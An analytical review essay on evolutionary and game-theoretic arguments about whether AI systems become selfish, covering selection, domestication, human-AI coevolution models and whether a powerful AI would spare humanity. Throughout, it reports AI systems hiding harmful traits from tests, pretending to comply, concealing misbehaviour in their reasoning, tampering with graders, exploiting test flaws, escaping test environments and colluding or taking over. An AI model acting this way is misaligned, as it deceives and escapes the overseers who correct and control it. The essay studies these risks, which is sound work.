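Hendrycks wouldn't rely on a sufficiently intelligent AI discovering that harming people is wrong. He says this would make people safe only if moral truths exist, reason can discover them, they are good for humans, and the AI acts on them. He doubts all of these conditions. An AI that wanted to maximise total pleasure might replace people with digital minds that needed less space and energy. One that followed Kant might refuse to kill or lie to people but do nothing to help them flourish. These examples show only that intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness.

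Hendrycks is more hopeful about measures that change which systems succeed. Developers could reward good behaviour in training and add an artificial conscience, a separate component that blocks immoral actions. Governments could regulate AI as they regulate aircraft. Such laws can counter selection for selfishness by making harmful traits costly to the companies that use them, but competing companies and countries have reasons to weaken them.

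AI systems might also restrain each other, as hunter-gatherer bands restrain bullies. Hendrycks calls such a coalition an AI "Leviathan", after Hobbes, and thinks it may be the best defence against a selfish AI. It would be useless against a system stronger than all the others combined, and its members might collude against people. To prevent collusion, he suggests making AI systems depend on human wellbeing. He compares this arrangement to coral, which receives up to 90% of the organic material produced by the algae inside it. But since AI systems would be more efficient without people, he expects selection to work against any dependence people imposed.

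Hendrycks also advises against giving AI systems rights in the next several decades, because rights would limit people's influence over which systems spread. Salib and Goldstein want to grant property rights early but oppose a right to reproduce. The two proposals conflict less if people keep control of copying. But an AI with money could pay someone to copy it, so a ban on reproduction would have to cover people acting on its behalf.

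### The domestication reply

In *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They argue that natural selection comes in degrees and that AI development is far from the kind that produced lions.

Boudry and Friederich use a framework by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" according to features such as how accurately their members copy themselves and how much success depends on the members' own characteristics. In typical biological evolution, small random changes pass from parents to offspring, and no one chooses which offspring survive. AI engineers, by contrast, make large deliberate changes, borrow ideas from competitors and decide which systems to release. Boudry and Friederich consider the engineers' control over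 which systems are released the most important difference. They say Hendrycks uses a minimal definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection.

Their main comparison is with dogs. Dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, so they meet Lewontin's conditions. But breeders generally prefer friendly dogs and kill aggressive ones or stop them from breeding, and many breeds have become gentle and obedient as a result. An animal is domesticated, in the usual biological sense, if people control its reproduction. By this standard AI is domesticated too, because people decide which systems to build and release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 and GPT-5.

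Boudry and Friederich stress that domestication doesn't guarantee safety. Breeders have made some dogs aggressive, and an army could develop AI for killing. In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), a shorter version for general readers, Boudry adds that even hostile governments would not want weapons that turned on their makers. This is a good reason to expect governments to avoid such weapons if they can recognise them. But the leaders in Hendrycks's hypothetical war don't want to lose control either, and they accept the risk because they fear defeat more.

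Boudry and Friederich also argue that market competition does not necessarily make technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to costly legal settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power is now among the safest energy sources per unit of energy, although critics predicted that competition would erode its safety standards.

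These cases show that competition does not always erode safety. They are weaker evidence that competition improves it, since both industries are strictly regulated and a plane crash is hard to hide. Hendrycks cites aviation to argue for regulating AI, noting that deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95% in two decades. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI can fail in many more ways than a reactor and that engineers understand it less well. They reply that early plant breeders knew nothing about genes and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes, but that this ignorance did not make crops generally tend towards selfishness.

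Boudry and Friederich partly agree with Hendrycks. They accept that selection could favour seeking dominance and resisting shutdown in feral AI systems, meaning those that copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing power and money. They therefore think people must keep control of copying. Even without that control, they say, intelligent systems might avoid blind selection by planning their own development. That would not necessarily help people, because the systems would be planning for their own purposes.

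### What breeders can't see

When Boudry and Friederich introduce domestication, they quote a passage in which Darwin wrote that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". This limit is also the main weakness of their comparison, because a breeder can select against a dog that bites but not against a tendency that never shows.

Hendrycks gives the example of Volkswagen, which sold cars with software that reduced emissions during official tests and allowed more pollution on the road. Regulators meant to reward clean cars but rewarded cars that passed the test. AI training has a similar problem. If people reward answers they believe are true, a model can do well by producing answers that match what they already think. Buyers, too, can choose AI systems only by how they appear.

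Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would hide selfish aims only if it already had them, so the argument risks being circular. This is a fair objection to anyone who uses deception to explain how selfishness first arose. But selection can act on traits that arise by chance, so a harmful tendency could appear by accident in training and then spread because tests remove only the systems that reveal it. Boudry and Friederich are right that this would count as natural selection only if the tendency built up over many generations without developers stopping it.

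Suppose 2% of AI systems have a hidden harmful trait, and developers copy them 10% more often than other systems in each generation because they seem to perform better. If no test detects the trait, more than half of all systems will have it after 41 generations. If testers remove 10% of carriers in each generation, the ratio of carriers to other systems changes by a factor of 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 per generation, so the trait slowly disappears. If the trait brings no advantage, its share stays at about 2% even without a test.

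An imperfect test can be enough if it removes systems with hidden traits faster than those traits help them spread. The dispute depends on how much the traits help a system spread and how often people detect them, and neither side offers estimates. The detection rate might also fall over time, because the systems with hidden traits that survive each test tend to be the hardest to catch.

### AI as an evolving population

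In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They think current research could soon produce AI that can evolve in ecosystem scenarios.

Tierra, an early example of ecosystem evolution, was a closed digital environment in which programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there, followed by parasites of the parasites. A more recent system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, uses a language model to rewrite coding agents, tests the new versions and keeps the promising ones. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, objects that people still choose the coding tests that largely determine which agents reproduce.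 That makes it a breeder system, though the breeders no longer design each variant.

Müller and colleagues also challenge the comparison with farm animals. Farmers bred cows for milk and sheep for wool, and neither trait made the animals harder to control. Developers are selecting AI for intelligence, the trait that allows people to control other species. The NESS (2026), a blog post about their work, notes that humanity has never bred an animal more intelligent than itself. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose chess moves, so it provides little evidence about systems that can plan and act in the wider world.

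The two sides also disagree about what happens after developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, which lets anyone copy and modify it. Müller and colleagues argue that later users may select for virality or the ability to evade filters, even if the original developer selected for obedience. Boudry replies that thousands of independent breeders shaped dogs and crops too. He accepts that some people will breed harmful AI, much as tobacco companies designed addictive cigarettes, but says the harm would come from human intentions and not from blind evolution. This reply defends his distinction between breeding and blind selection, but it is less reassuring about the outcome, since cigarettes spread around the world while killing many of the people who bought them.

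If AI did become feral, attempts to eliminate it could make matters worse. Müller and colleagues compare this to antibiotics, which kill most bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Boudry agrees with the comparison and thinks AI will probably escape control in this way at some point. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI helping to hunt down feral systems. This would work only if the obedient AI stayed obedient and at least roughly as capable as the feral systems.

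The exchange continued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026. Boudry called it an overstatement to say that AI is close to dangerous evolution. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, appealed to the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible harm. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argued that regulators can't act on the difference between breeding and an ecosystem until they can measure it, so they proposed assessing how far each deployed system is able to evolve.

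Selection might also bring humans and AI together. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, consider whether the two could come to evolve as a single unit. There are precedents in biology, such as mitochondria, which supply energy in complex cells. They descend from free-living bacteria but now reproduce only as part of the cell, so mitochondria and cell each benefit from the other's survival, even though their ancestors were not kin.

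Close cooperation alone would not make humans and AI a single unit of selection. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* distinguishes changes in how information is passed on from transitions that also create a new, higher-level unit of selection. For humans and AI to form such a unit, particular combinations of people and AI would have to reproduce together and pass on their shared traits. People can now replace one AI system with another in minutes, and children don't inherit their parents' systems, so humans and AI don't depend on each other to reproduce the way a cell and its mitochondria do.

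## Lo and Zhao's model of humans and AI evolving together

Mitochondria survive because cells need them. In his 1863 essay "Darwin among the Machines", the writer Samuel Butler made a similar argument about people. He supposed that "the machines will treat us kindly" because they would depend on us as much as we depend on the lower animals. But we depend on farm animals and still keep many of them in factory farms, so the comparison isn't very reassuring.

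Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, turn Butler's conjecture into a mathematical model. They ask when natural selection would favour AI that benefits people, and whether it would favour enough of this behaviour for people to survive. They find that AI's dependence on people is not enough, and that people must also direct their help to the AI systems that have helped them. This is a working paper, in a draft dated 18 November 2026, so the results may change.

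### Copies, lineages and shared failures

The individuals in the model are copies of AI systems, each using a fixed amount of computing power. Copies that inherit the same behaviour, such as those of one model family, form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, so 25 to 120 AI generations pass in one human generation.

A self-directed copy puts all its resources into replication, for example by earning revenue that pays for more copies. An aligned copy spends a fraction *c* of its resources on a service to people, such as public health work. "Aligned" describes only the copy's behavior, not its goals. Each lineage inherits a probability that its copies will act in the aligned way.

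Because the copies in a lineage share weights and infrastructure, a single fault, power shortage or shutdown can stop them all. People can then restore some of them and may choose the ones that have been useful. Lo and Zhao call this choice "targeting".

Alignment gives a lineage no advantage without targeting. Suppose its work makes people richer, and they spend the money on computing power for every kind of AI. Competing lineages gain just as much without giving anything up to help people, so they outgrow it. Animal altruism faces the same difficulty.

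### Alignment as insurance

Growth compounds, so a lineage that triples nine times and then loses every copy has no descendants. Over many generations, selection favours the mix of behaviour with the highest compounded growth, which may differ from the mix with the highest average growth in a single period.

Suppose that in nine periods of ten, aligned copies double and self-directed copies triple (these numbers are illustrative and not from the paper). In the tenth, the whole lineage fails, and people keep every aligned copy running but restore no self-directed ones. If a share *f* of the copies is aligned, the lineage multiplies by 2*f* + 3(1 − *f*) = 3 − *f* in a normal period and by *f* in a failure. Over ten periods, it multiplies by (3 − *f*)⁹ × *f*.

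| Aligned share | Normal period | Failure | Ten periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| **10%** | 2.9 | 0.1 | 1,451 |
| **30%** | 2.7 | 0.3 | 2,288 |
| **50%** | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1,907 |
| **100%** | 2.0 | 1 | 512 |

The lineage grows fastest when 30% of its copies are aligned. Self-directed copies do better on average in any one period (2.7 against 1.9 for aligned copies), but a lineage made up only of them dies out at the first failure. Including aligned copies lowers the average but lets the lineage survive. Only copies that happened to act in the aligned way survive a failure, but their successors inherit the same 30% probability of acting that way, so the mix returns.

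If people also restore half of the self-directed copies, a fully self-directed lineage multiplies by 3⁹ × ½, or about 9,842, and the 30% mix by only 4,957. The best share of aligned copies falls to zero. With these numbers, alignment disappears once people restore a quarter of the self-directed copies.

None of this requires an AI to care about people or to plan for its own survival. The lineage gains more from alignment than it gives up, so this isn't altruism at the level of the lineage either.

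### How accurate people must be, and how dependent AI

Let *p* be the probability of a failure in each generation. People restore an aligned copy with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures the accuracy of their targeting. Let *a* be the lineage's own capacity to restore copies, as a fraction of what people can do. If people offer nothing except restoration, selection favours an aligned share of

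*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *a*) / (2*s* − 1),

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. The term *p*/*c* is the value of the insurance. The rest is protection that copies get without being aligned, either because people restore the wrong ones or because the lineage restores its own.

With a 2% chance of failure and an alignment cost of 10%, the favoured share is 20% if targeting is perfect and the lineage depends fully on people. The share falls to about 15% if targeting is 95% accurate, and to 4% if the lineage can also restore copies a tenth as well as people can.

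Setting the formula to zero gives two limits. Selection favours some alignment only if targeting accuracy is above

*s*(min) = [(1 − *p*)*c*(1 + *a*) + *p*] / [(1 − *p*)*c* + 2*p*],

and only if the lineage's own capacity is below

*a*(max) = (2*s* − 1)*p* / [(1 − *p*)*c*] − (1 − *s*).

In the example, alignment requires people to be more than 85.5% accurate, even if the lineage depends on them completely. Even with perfect accuracy, alignment disappears once the lineage can do about a fifth of what people do.

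People could also reward aligned copies in normal times. If the reward is a fraction *B* of what a copy normally produces, selection favours full alignment when

(2*s* − 1)*B* ≥ *c*.

Lo and Zhao note that their condition resembles Hamilton's rule, with 2*s* − 1 in place of relatedness. This partly answers Hendrycks's point that AI shares no genes with people, since accurate rewards could take the place of kinship. At 90% accuracy, 2*s* − 1 is 0.8, so an alignment cost of 10% requires a reward of at least 12.5%. Rewards look more promising than restoration because they work even if failures are rare, and because customers already pay for AI they find useful.

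### How the conditions can break down

A lineage could spend resources on self-repair instead of on people. In the model, selection favours whichever use gives more protection. If people are 95% accurate and alignment carries a 10% penalty, each unit of resources spent on alignment brings nine units of human restoration. Once a unit spent on self-repair brings more than nine, the share of resources that selection favours spending on people drops straight to zero.

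Growth alone can have the same effect, because a larger AI population must share the available human help. Suppose a lineage's own capacity starts at a twentieth of the human help available per copy. If the AI population grows fivefold, the ratio rises to a quarter, above the limit of about a fifth. Alignment then disappears, even though the technology hasn't improved and people haven't become less accurate. The loss is permanent if AI can keep growing without human help. This applies to help that people have to divide, such as hardware or engineers' time. One software patch, by contrast, can repair every copy, as Lo and Zhao assume in another part of the paper.

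People may also stop targeting. Suppose checking how AI systems behave reduces a person's payoff by 1, and the resulting alignment gives each person 10. Those who check end up with 9 and those who don't with 10, so each person would rather leave it to others. If the people who check receive an extra 2, checking becomes worthwhile, but only while enough of them do it to keep AI aligned.

The model's least realistic assumption is that checking is an inherited human trait. Governments could instead tax everyone to pay for the checks. But the free-rider problem doesn't depend on inheritance. A company that tests AI systems carefully pays the whole cost, while its competitors share the benefit.

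### Enough alignment for people to survive

Selection can favour some alignment and still favour too little. In the model, aligned activity speeds up human population growth and self-directed activity slows it down, and both effects increase as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If there is no limit to this increase, the aligned share must be above

harm / (harm + benefit),

where harm is the effect of one unit of self-directed activity and benefit that of one unit of aligned activity. If the harm is half the benefit, more than a third of AI activity must be aligned. An AI population that settled at 20% would go on helping people while their numbers fell.

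If AI can outgrow people without their help, the human population shrinks towards zero. But if no copy of the AI can recover from a failure without people, each failure does more damage as people become fewer. The AI population then shrinks too, its harmful influence weakens, and the human population survives. Butler was partly right about this case, because complete dependence prevents extinction even if it doesn't produce enough alignment for people to thrive.

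In intermediate cases, chance affects the outcome. Lo and Zhao simulated AI that could partly restore itself, in a world where a larger human population could provide more help. In one run, five failures in the first human generation slowed the growth of AI, which gave people time to become numerous enough to keep it aligned. Another run with the same starting point had only one failure, and the human population declined. Alignment became sufficient within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 runs.

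Lo and Zhao tested how demanding the requirement is by trying 400,000 combinations of assumptions for AI that depends entirely on human restoration. The favoured share was high enough in only 2.4% of them. A reward of 20% raised this to 36.4%, and four more favourable ranges of assumptions together raised it to 99.7%. Nobody has measured the quantities involved, so these percentages are not probabilities of human survival.

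### Penalties and apparent compliance

For now, people can do more than restore and reward AI, because they decide which systems to deploy. Suppose they cut the replication of any copy they judge to be self-directed, and 10% of their judgements are wrong. Complying reduces a copy's growth by 10%, pretending to comply reduces it by 15%, and replicating outside human control reduces it by 20%. Lo and Zhao compare how fast each type would grow, relative to a self-directed copy that nobody penalised.

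| Penalty | Self-directed | Complies | Pretends | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| **30%** | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| **90%** | 0.190 | 0.819 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

Compliance wins only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A lighter penalty doesn't deter self-directed copies, and a heavier one punishes the compliant copies that people misjudge so much that pretending becomes the better choice.

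Better tests would widen this range. Under the same formulas, no penalty would be too heavy if only 5% of judgements were wrong. The model also assumes that pretending always works, but if tests caught some of the pretenders, heavy penalties would deter them too. The case for accurate tests is therefore stronger than the case for light penalties.

Pretence is a realistic concern. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which developers penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide it. Lo and Zhao also cite the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, during which OpenAI's agents tried to fool or tamper with the system that graded them.

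Even genuine compliance may not last once people lose control of replication. If people no longer favour aligned copies, and alignment reduces replication by 5% per AI generation, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed copies falls by about 92% in 50 AI generations, or roughly one human generation.

### What the insurance argument assumes

Mixing helps only if the copies in a lineage act independently, so that some are aligned when a failure strikes. But copies of one model share their weights and may well behave alike. An appendix considers the opposite extreme, in which all of a lineage's copies do the same thing in each generation. Mixing then brings no benefit, and selection favours either full alignment or none. With a 2% chance of failure, a 10% cost and perfect targeting, alignment would disappear once the lineage's own capacity reached about 0.6% of people's, compared with 20%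 when copies act independently.

Failures must also be severe enough that copies leave no successors unless someone restores them. Lo and Zhao have no record of such failures from which to estimate their frequency. A company would probably restart a failed system because customers pay for it, so targeting would be accurate only to the extent that customers pay for what benefits people in general.

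Selection may be too slow for its long-run result to matter. In three simulated cases, the typical AI population needed between 600 and 2,200 generations to come close to the favoured mix. Even 600 generations would take about 300 years, and both AI and the institutions that govern it will presumably change long before then.

Lo and Zhao acknowledge that the model also leaves out AI systems that anticipate selection and deliberately change their behaviour. They disclose that they used ChatGPT and Claude to derive some of the mathematics, so independent checks of the proofs would be useful.

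### When AI no longer needs people

Bargaining theory leads to a similar conclusion without any shared failures. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, compares what each side gets from a bargain with what it would have without the other. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, which can be less than it would have on its own. If an AI could outbid people for land and energy, people might accept a deal that left them worse off than before AI existed, because refusing would leave them even worse off.

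Suppose an AI doesn't care about people and could produce a fraction *θ* of its output without them. It will give up at most 1 − *θ* of the available resources to keep their help. Let *x* be the share people need to be as well off as they were before AI. Trade can leave both sides better off only if

*x* < 1 − *θ*.

If AI made resources ten times as productive in human hands, people would need only a tenth of them. But the AI would gain from keeping people only if it would lose more than a tenth of its output without them. So a comparative advantage is not enough, and people must add more than they need. Even then, an AI with strong bargaining power might pay them only enough to keep them working.

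People could also protect themselves by being able to harm the AI. Mohseni doesn't count this as mutualism, because the AI would be better off if people didn't exist.

Some biological partners have declined or disappeared after something else took over their work. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do their essential work. Most of the horse and mule population in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced the animals.

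Mohseni also considers AI that cares about people. If aligned systems leave 10% of resources to people and misaligned ones leave nothing, the misaligned systems grow faster unless sanctions take at least 10% of their resources on average. Monitors that catch half of the misaligned systems and take 30% of the resources of those caught would be enough, since the average loss is 15%. But if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, fewer of them do their job as misalignment spreads. With these numbers, misaligned systems take over once they make up more than a third of the population.

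Mohseni assumes here that AI will stop needing people, but accepts that new tasks for people might keep appearing. An AI that could get everything it wanted without taking anything from people would also leave them no worse off than before.

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, is more optimistic about mutualism if institutions regulate it. The model uses linked equations for human wellbeing, AI development, governance and conflict. Of the simulations, which began from a grid of starting points, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AI and 7% to a state in which neither side gained much. On a coexistence index, moderate governance scored 0.991, no governance 0.320 and excessive governance 0.352.

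These results are weak evidence that governance would work, because the equations already assume that governance reduces conflict. Chakraborty describes them as illustrations, not measurements of real societies. The paper also proves that the system settles into a single stable state if governance and other restraints outweigh the mutual reinforcement between humans and AI. But it calls any such state "coexistence", so the proof doesn't show that people do well in it. The model also leaves out the main danger in the other two models, which is that an AI that contributes less can multiply at the expense of one that contributes more.

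### Mixed populations in which only people adapt

Cooperative AI might also change how people treat one another. *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) models people who play single prisoner's dilemmas with each other and with AI, and who sometimes copy other players. "Samaritan" AI helps everyone, while "discriminatory" AI can identify people who cooperate and helps only them.

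Suppose helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the other player 3. A person who meets a Samaritan gets 2 points by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so Samaritans reward defection. But they also set an example that people may copy. A person who meets a Discriminatory AI gets 2 points by cooperating and none by defecting.

The type of AI that produces more cooperation depends on how closely people attend to success when they choose whom to copy. In the model, a number called the intensity of selection, *β*, represents this. The probability of copying a player who is doing 1 point worse is 1 / (1 + *e*^*β*), which is 48% at *β* = 0.1 and less than 1% at *β* = 5. Booker and colleagues found that Samaritans produced more cooperation at low intensities, when people often copy them despite their lower payoffs, and that Discriminatory AI produced more at high intensities.

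For a very large population, the equations imply that everyone ends up cooperating if Samaritans make up more than 1 − *e*^(−*β*) of all players. This threshold is about 10% at *β* = 0.1 but over 99% at *β* = 5. (The preprint's simplified version of it contains an algebraic error.) With Discriminatory AI, cooperation is advantageous once the AI share exceeds the cost of helping divided by the benefit, which is one in three here. Indirect reciprocity has the same condition, with the chance of knowing someone's reputation in place of the AI share.

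Other work also gives AI a fixed role. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports models in which a small fraction of unconditional cooperators is enough to stabilise cooperation. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) studies how people's strategies evolve around AI that always makes or insists on fair offers. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof (2025), in *Serious Games*, expect both humans and AI to adapt and reach a balance between competition and cooperation, but they argue by analogy with existing games and build no new model.

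A designer who controls the AI can keep it a Samaritan. But if AI systems compete to be copied, a Samaritan gives up resources to help everyone and gets no special reward for it. By Lo and Zhao's reasoning, it would be copied less than systems that keep their resources, however much it helped human cooperation.

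## The dispute over whether a powerful AI would be slightly kind

A Samaritan AI that gets nothing in return must have some other reason to help, and so must any AI that no longer needs people. Once an AI can do all of people's work and has nothing to fear from them, neither trade nor deterrence gives it a reason to leave them alone. It would then spare them only if it cared about them for their own sake, which is altruism in the psychological sense.

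Researchers disagree about whether a powerful AI would care even slightly about humans, and whether slight concern would be enough. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, thinks both are plausible. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the right kind of concern is very unlikely to appear unless someone works out how to build it in.

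### What it would cost to spare people

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares repeats the conclusion of his model with Benson-Tilsen that an AI's indifference wouldn't protect people. An indifferent AI could take the energy in Earth's plants and animals as well as the Sun's. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, Earth would freeze. People might also build a second superintelligence that could threaten the first, and killing people could be easier than watching them forever.

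Christiano replied in the comments that Soares should put numbers on this. He guessed that killing humanity would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Most of that gain would come from speed, because industry growing as fast as possible would ruin Earth's climate, and he thought keeping the planet livable would delay the AI by about a month. With so little to gain, even a tiny preference about humans would matter more than the resources.

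Yudkowsky gives a similar figure in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, where he estimates that Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be $77. Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who would like it, and Yudkowsky argues that an AI likewise wouldn't give up sunlight merely because it had plenty. He later explained that Arnault could easily spend the money if he wanted to, so the outcome depends almost entirely on whether he wants to.

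So the two sides largely agree that an AI would give up little by sparing people. An AI that cared about people even slightly might therefore spare them, though an indifferent one would still have no reason to. Yudkowsky accepts this in *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, an interview for a cryptocurrency podcast, but says that getting an AI to care a tiny bit is the same problem as getting it to care completely. He compares it to writing a computer system that runs Windows 11 only a tiny fraction of the time, which would still require someone to write all of Windows 11.

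The comparison is fair if concern for people is one complicated thing that engineers must fully specify, but less convincing if concern can arise unplanned. Christiano expects an AI's preferences to be a messy collection, like human preferences, and thinks some of them could easily involve the civilisation that built it.

An AI that eventually had all the resources it wanted would lose nothing by sparing people, but Yudkowsky doesn't expect developers to settle for such an AI. He says that if OpenAI built an AI that went to live in the woods with a single solar panel, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also points to a security test in which OpenAI's o1-preview had to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system and restarted the program with a command that revealed the answer. Such persistence makes an AI more useful, so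 developers have reason to train for it. This makes an easily satisfied superintelligence seem less likely, but it doesn't show that the AI would seek unlimited energy.

### How much concern is enough

How much an AI would have to care depends on the game. In the calculation below, which is not in any of these posts, each player in Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma adds a fraction *v* of the other's payoff to its own. The table gives one player's total.

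| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 + 3*v* | 5*v* |
| **Player defects** | 5 | 1 + *v* |

Cooperation is better against a cooperator when 3 + 3*v* > 5, meaning *v* > 2/3, and against a defector when 5*v* > 1 + *v*, meaning *v* > 1/4.

| Weight on the other's payoff | Game |
|---|---|
| **Below 1/4** | Prisoner's dilemma |
| **Between 1/4 and 2/3** | Chicken |
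| **Above 2/3** | Cooperation is best whatever the other does |

Salib and Goldstein's payoffs are Axelrod's multiplied by 1,000, so the same thresholds apply to their model. An AI would have a reason to attack peaceful humans unless it valued their payoffs at least two-thirds as highly as its own. At a weight of one half, it would get 4.5 from peace and 5 from attacking, in Axelrod's units, but it would do better to yield if it expected humans to attack. Moderate concern on both sides therefore doesn't guarantee peace, because each side still gains by attacking if it expects the other to yield.

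Both thresholds are the cost of cooperating divided by what the other player gains. Cooperating with a cooperator costs 2 points and gives the other 3. Cooperating with a defector costs 1 and gives the other 4. In general, a player that puts weight *v* on another's benefit *b* will accept a cost *c* when

*v* > *c*/*b*.

This is Hamilton's rule with concern in place of relatedness. Suppose an AI has already won control, and sparing people would cost it a billionth of its resources. If human survival is worth as much to people as all those resources are to the AI, a weight of just over one billionth is enough. If survival is worth only a thousandth as much, the weight must be just over one millionth. Nobody knows how to compare the value of survival to people with the value of resources to an AI, so the exact threshold is uncertain, but it is tiny on either assumption.

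An AI with rivals would have to give human survival much more weight to spare people. Christiano thinks war between AI systems is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. A delay of a few days hardly matters to a single AI with the solar system to itself, but it could make an AI lose to an equal rival. If sparing people meant giving up a tenth of everything it could win, an AI would need to give their survival 100 million times as much weight as if sparing them meant giving up a billionth. Soares doubts such contests would last long, because he expects one AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly. Slight kindness would therefore help people most after the fighting ends, but they would have to survive until then.

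Christiano also mentions weaker AI systems that kill people to make threats credible, and AI that specifically wants Earth for a giant data centre. Very slight dislike could be as decisive as very slight kindness, because the gain in resources is small. He therefore thinks an AI takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, even though he considers slight kindness plausible.

### Would selection produce kindness again?

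Christiano starts from the fact that humans, the only example so far of a highly intelligent species, care a little about the weak. World income is roughly $100 trillion a year, so a trillionth of it is $100. He says most societies would spend far more than that to preserve the environment or to avoid killing people they mostly don't care about. He estimates that people would devote more than a millionth of their resources to protecting what weaker beings want, and finds it strange to be confident that an AI would devote a million times less.

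Factory farming is consistent with his argument. Giving up cheap meat would cost people a noticeable share of their income, and they don't care enough about chickens to pay it. A very rich AI could spare humanity for a far smaller share of its own.

In *niceness is unnatural*, Soares answers that human kindness is only one solution to a problem that other minds could solve differently. He accepts that kind people had more children because others trusted and allied with them. But an agent could also win trust through a record of honesty, or by letting others inspect its mind. In the model by DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, caring loses its special advantage once players can commit to an action instead, which gives this argument some support. Even a mind that adopted some of its partners' goals might differ from people in how much it adopted, how long its patience lasted and what it counted as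 cheating.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think empathy depends on a shared psychology. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that early humans predicted one another by using their own brains as a template. Imagining another person's pain when a rock lands on their toe would then hurt a little. An AI has no toes and doesn't start with a humanlike brain, so it must learn about human pain as a fact about something unlike itself. They therefore expect kindness to be more common among aliens that evolved in societies than among AI systems.

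This is a reasonable guess about where empathy comes from, and they present it as one. Christiano objects that a long list of causes makes human kindness look less like a fluke. If trading favours, living among allies and imagining other minds each made people somewhat kinder, other minds might well have different features with the same effect. He adds that any species that builds a powerful AI has reason to ask whether it will be kind, so he is not singling out a human peculiarity, as he would be if he expected AI to enjoy ice cream.

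He concedes that evolution formed human feelings before people could reason well, whereas developers keep training AI as it becomes more intelligent. An intelligent system could learn to do without kindness wherever kindness lowered its training score. This would matter only if training often penalised kindness.

Natural selection would have little effect on kindness this slight. If being kind reduced an AI's growth by one billionth per generation, the ratio of kind to unkind systems would fall by only about a millionth in 1,000 generations. Selection could much more easily eliminate the aligned systems in Mohseni's example, which give up 10%. It also wouldn't create such slight kindness, which would have to come from somewhere else.

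### Copying kindness from human writing

Language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, and their developers then reward them for being helpful and considerate. An AI could pick up evolved human traits this way without going through evolution itself. Christiano argues that AI systems learn to imitate people who are known to be kind, in a setting where kindness to people is a very good strategy. This is a better reason for hope than the analogy with evolution, because it relies on how developers build AI.

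The usual objection is that a system can learn the behaviour without the motive. When a listener to the Bankless podcast asked Yudkowsky whether human values are already embedded in the training data, he called this "a distant glimmer of hope". An AI that predicts people well probably understands a good deal about what moves them, and researchers might be able to use that knowledge, but the AI can understand a motive without having it. Yudkowsky adds that human morality isn't a separate, labelled part of what the AI knows, and that researchers have no obvious way to make it the AI's goal.

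In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also from the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice. Language models are often generous in economic games, but people can still retrain or replace them, so considerate behaviour also benefits the models. Their generosity is therefore weak evidence of how they would act if they no longer needed anyone's approval.

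Human writing also records plenty of cruelty. A system that copied people faithfully could copy the way they treat strangers, enemies or farm animals, depending on the situation. The influence of human writing may also fade. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects future AI to be shaped more and more by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for success. He also expects competition to favour determined systems that bend rules, because they would get more done in a hostile world.

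Recent incidents fit that worry. *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026), a CNN report, describes agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that escaped their test environments and hacked into other systems. The computer scientist Ben Goertzel told Egan that the models were "amoral" rather than evil and were only trying to complete their goals. Training on human writing evidently hadn't made them care enough about outsiders to stop.

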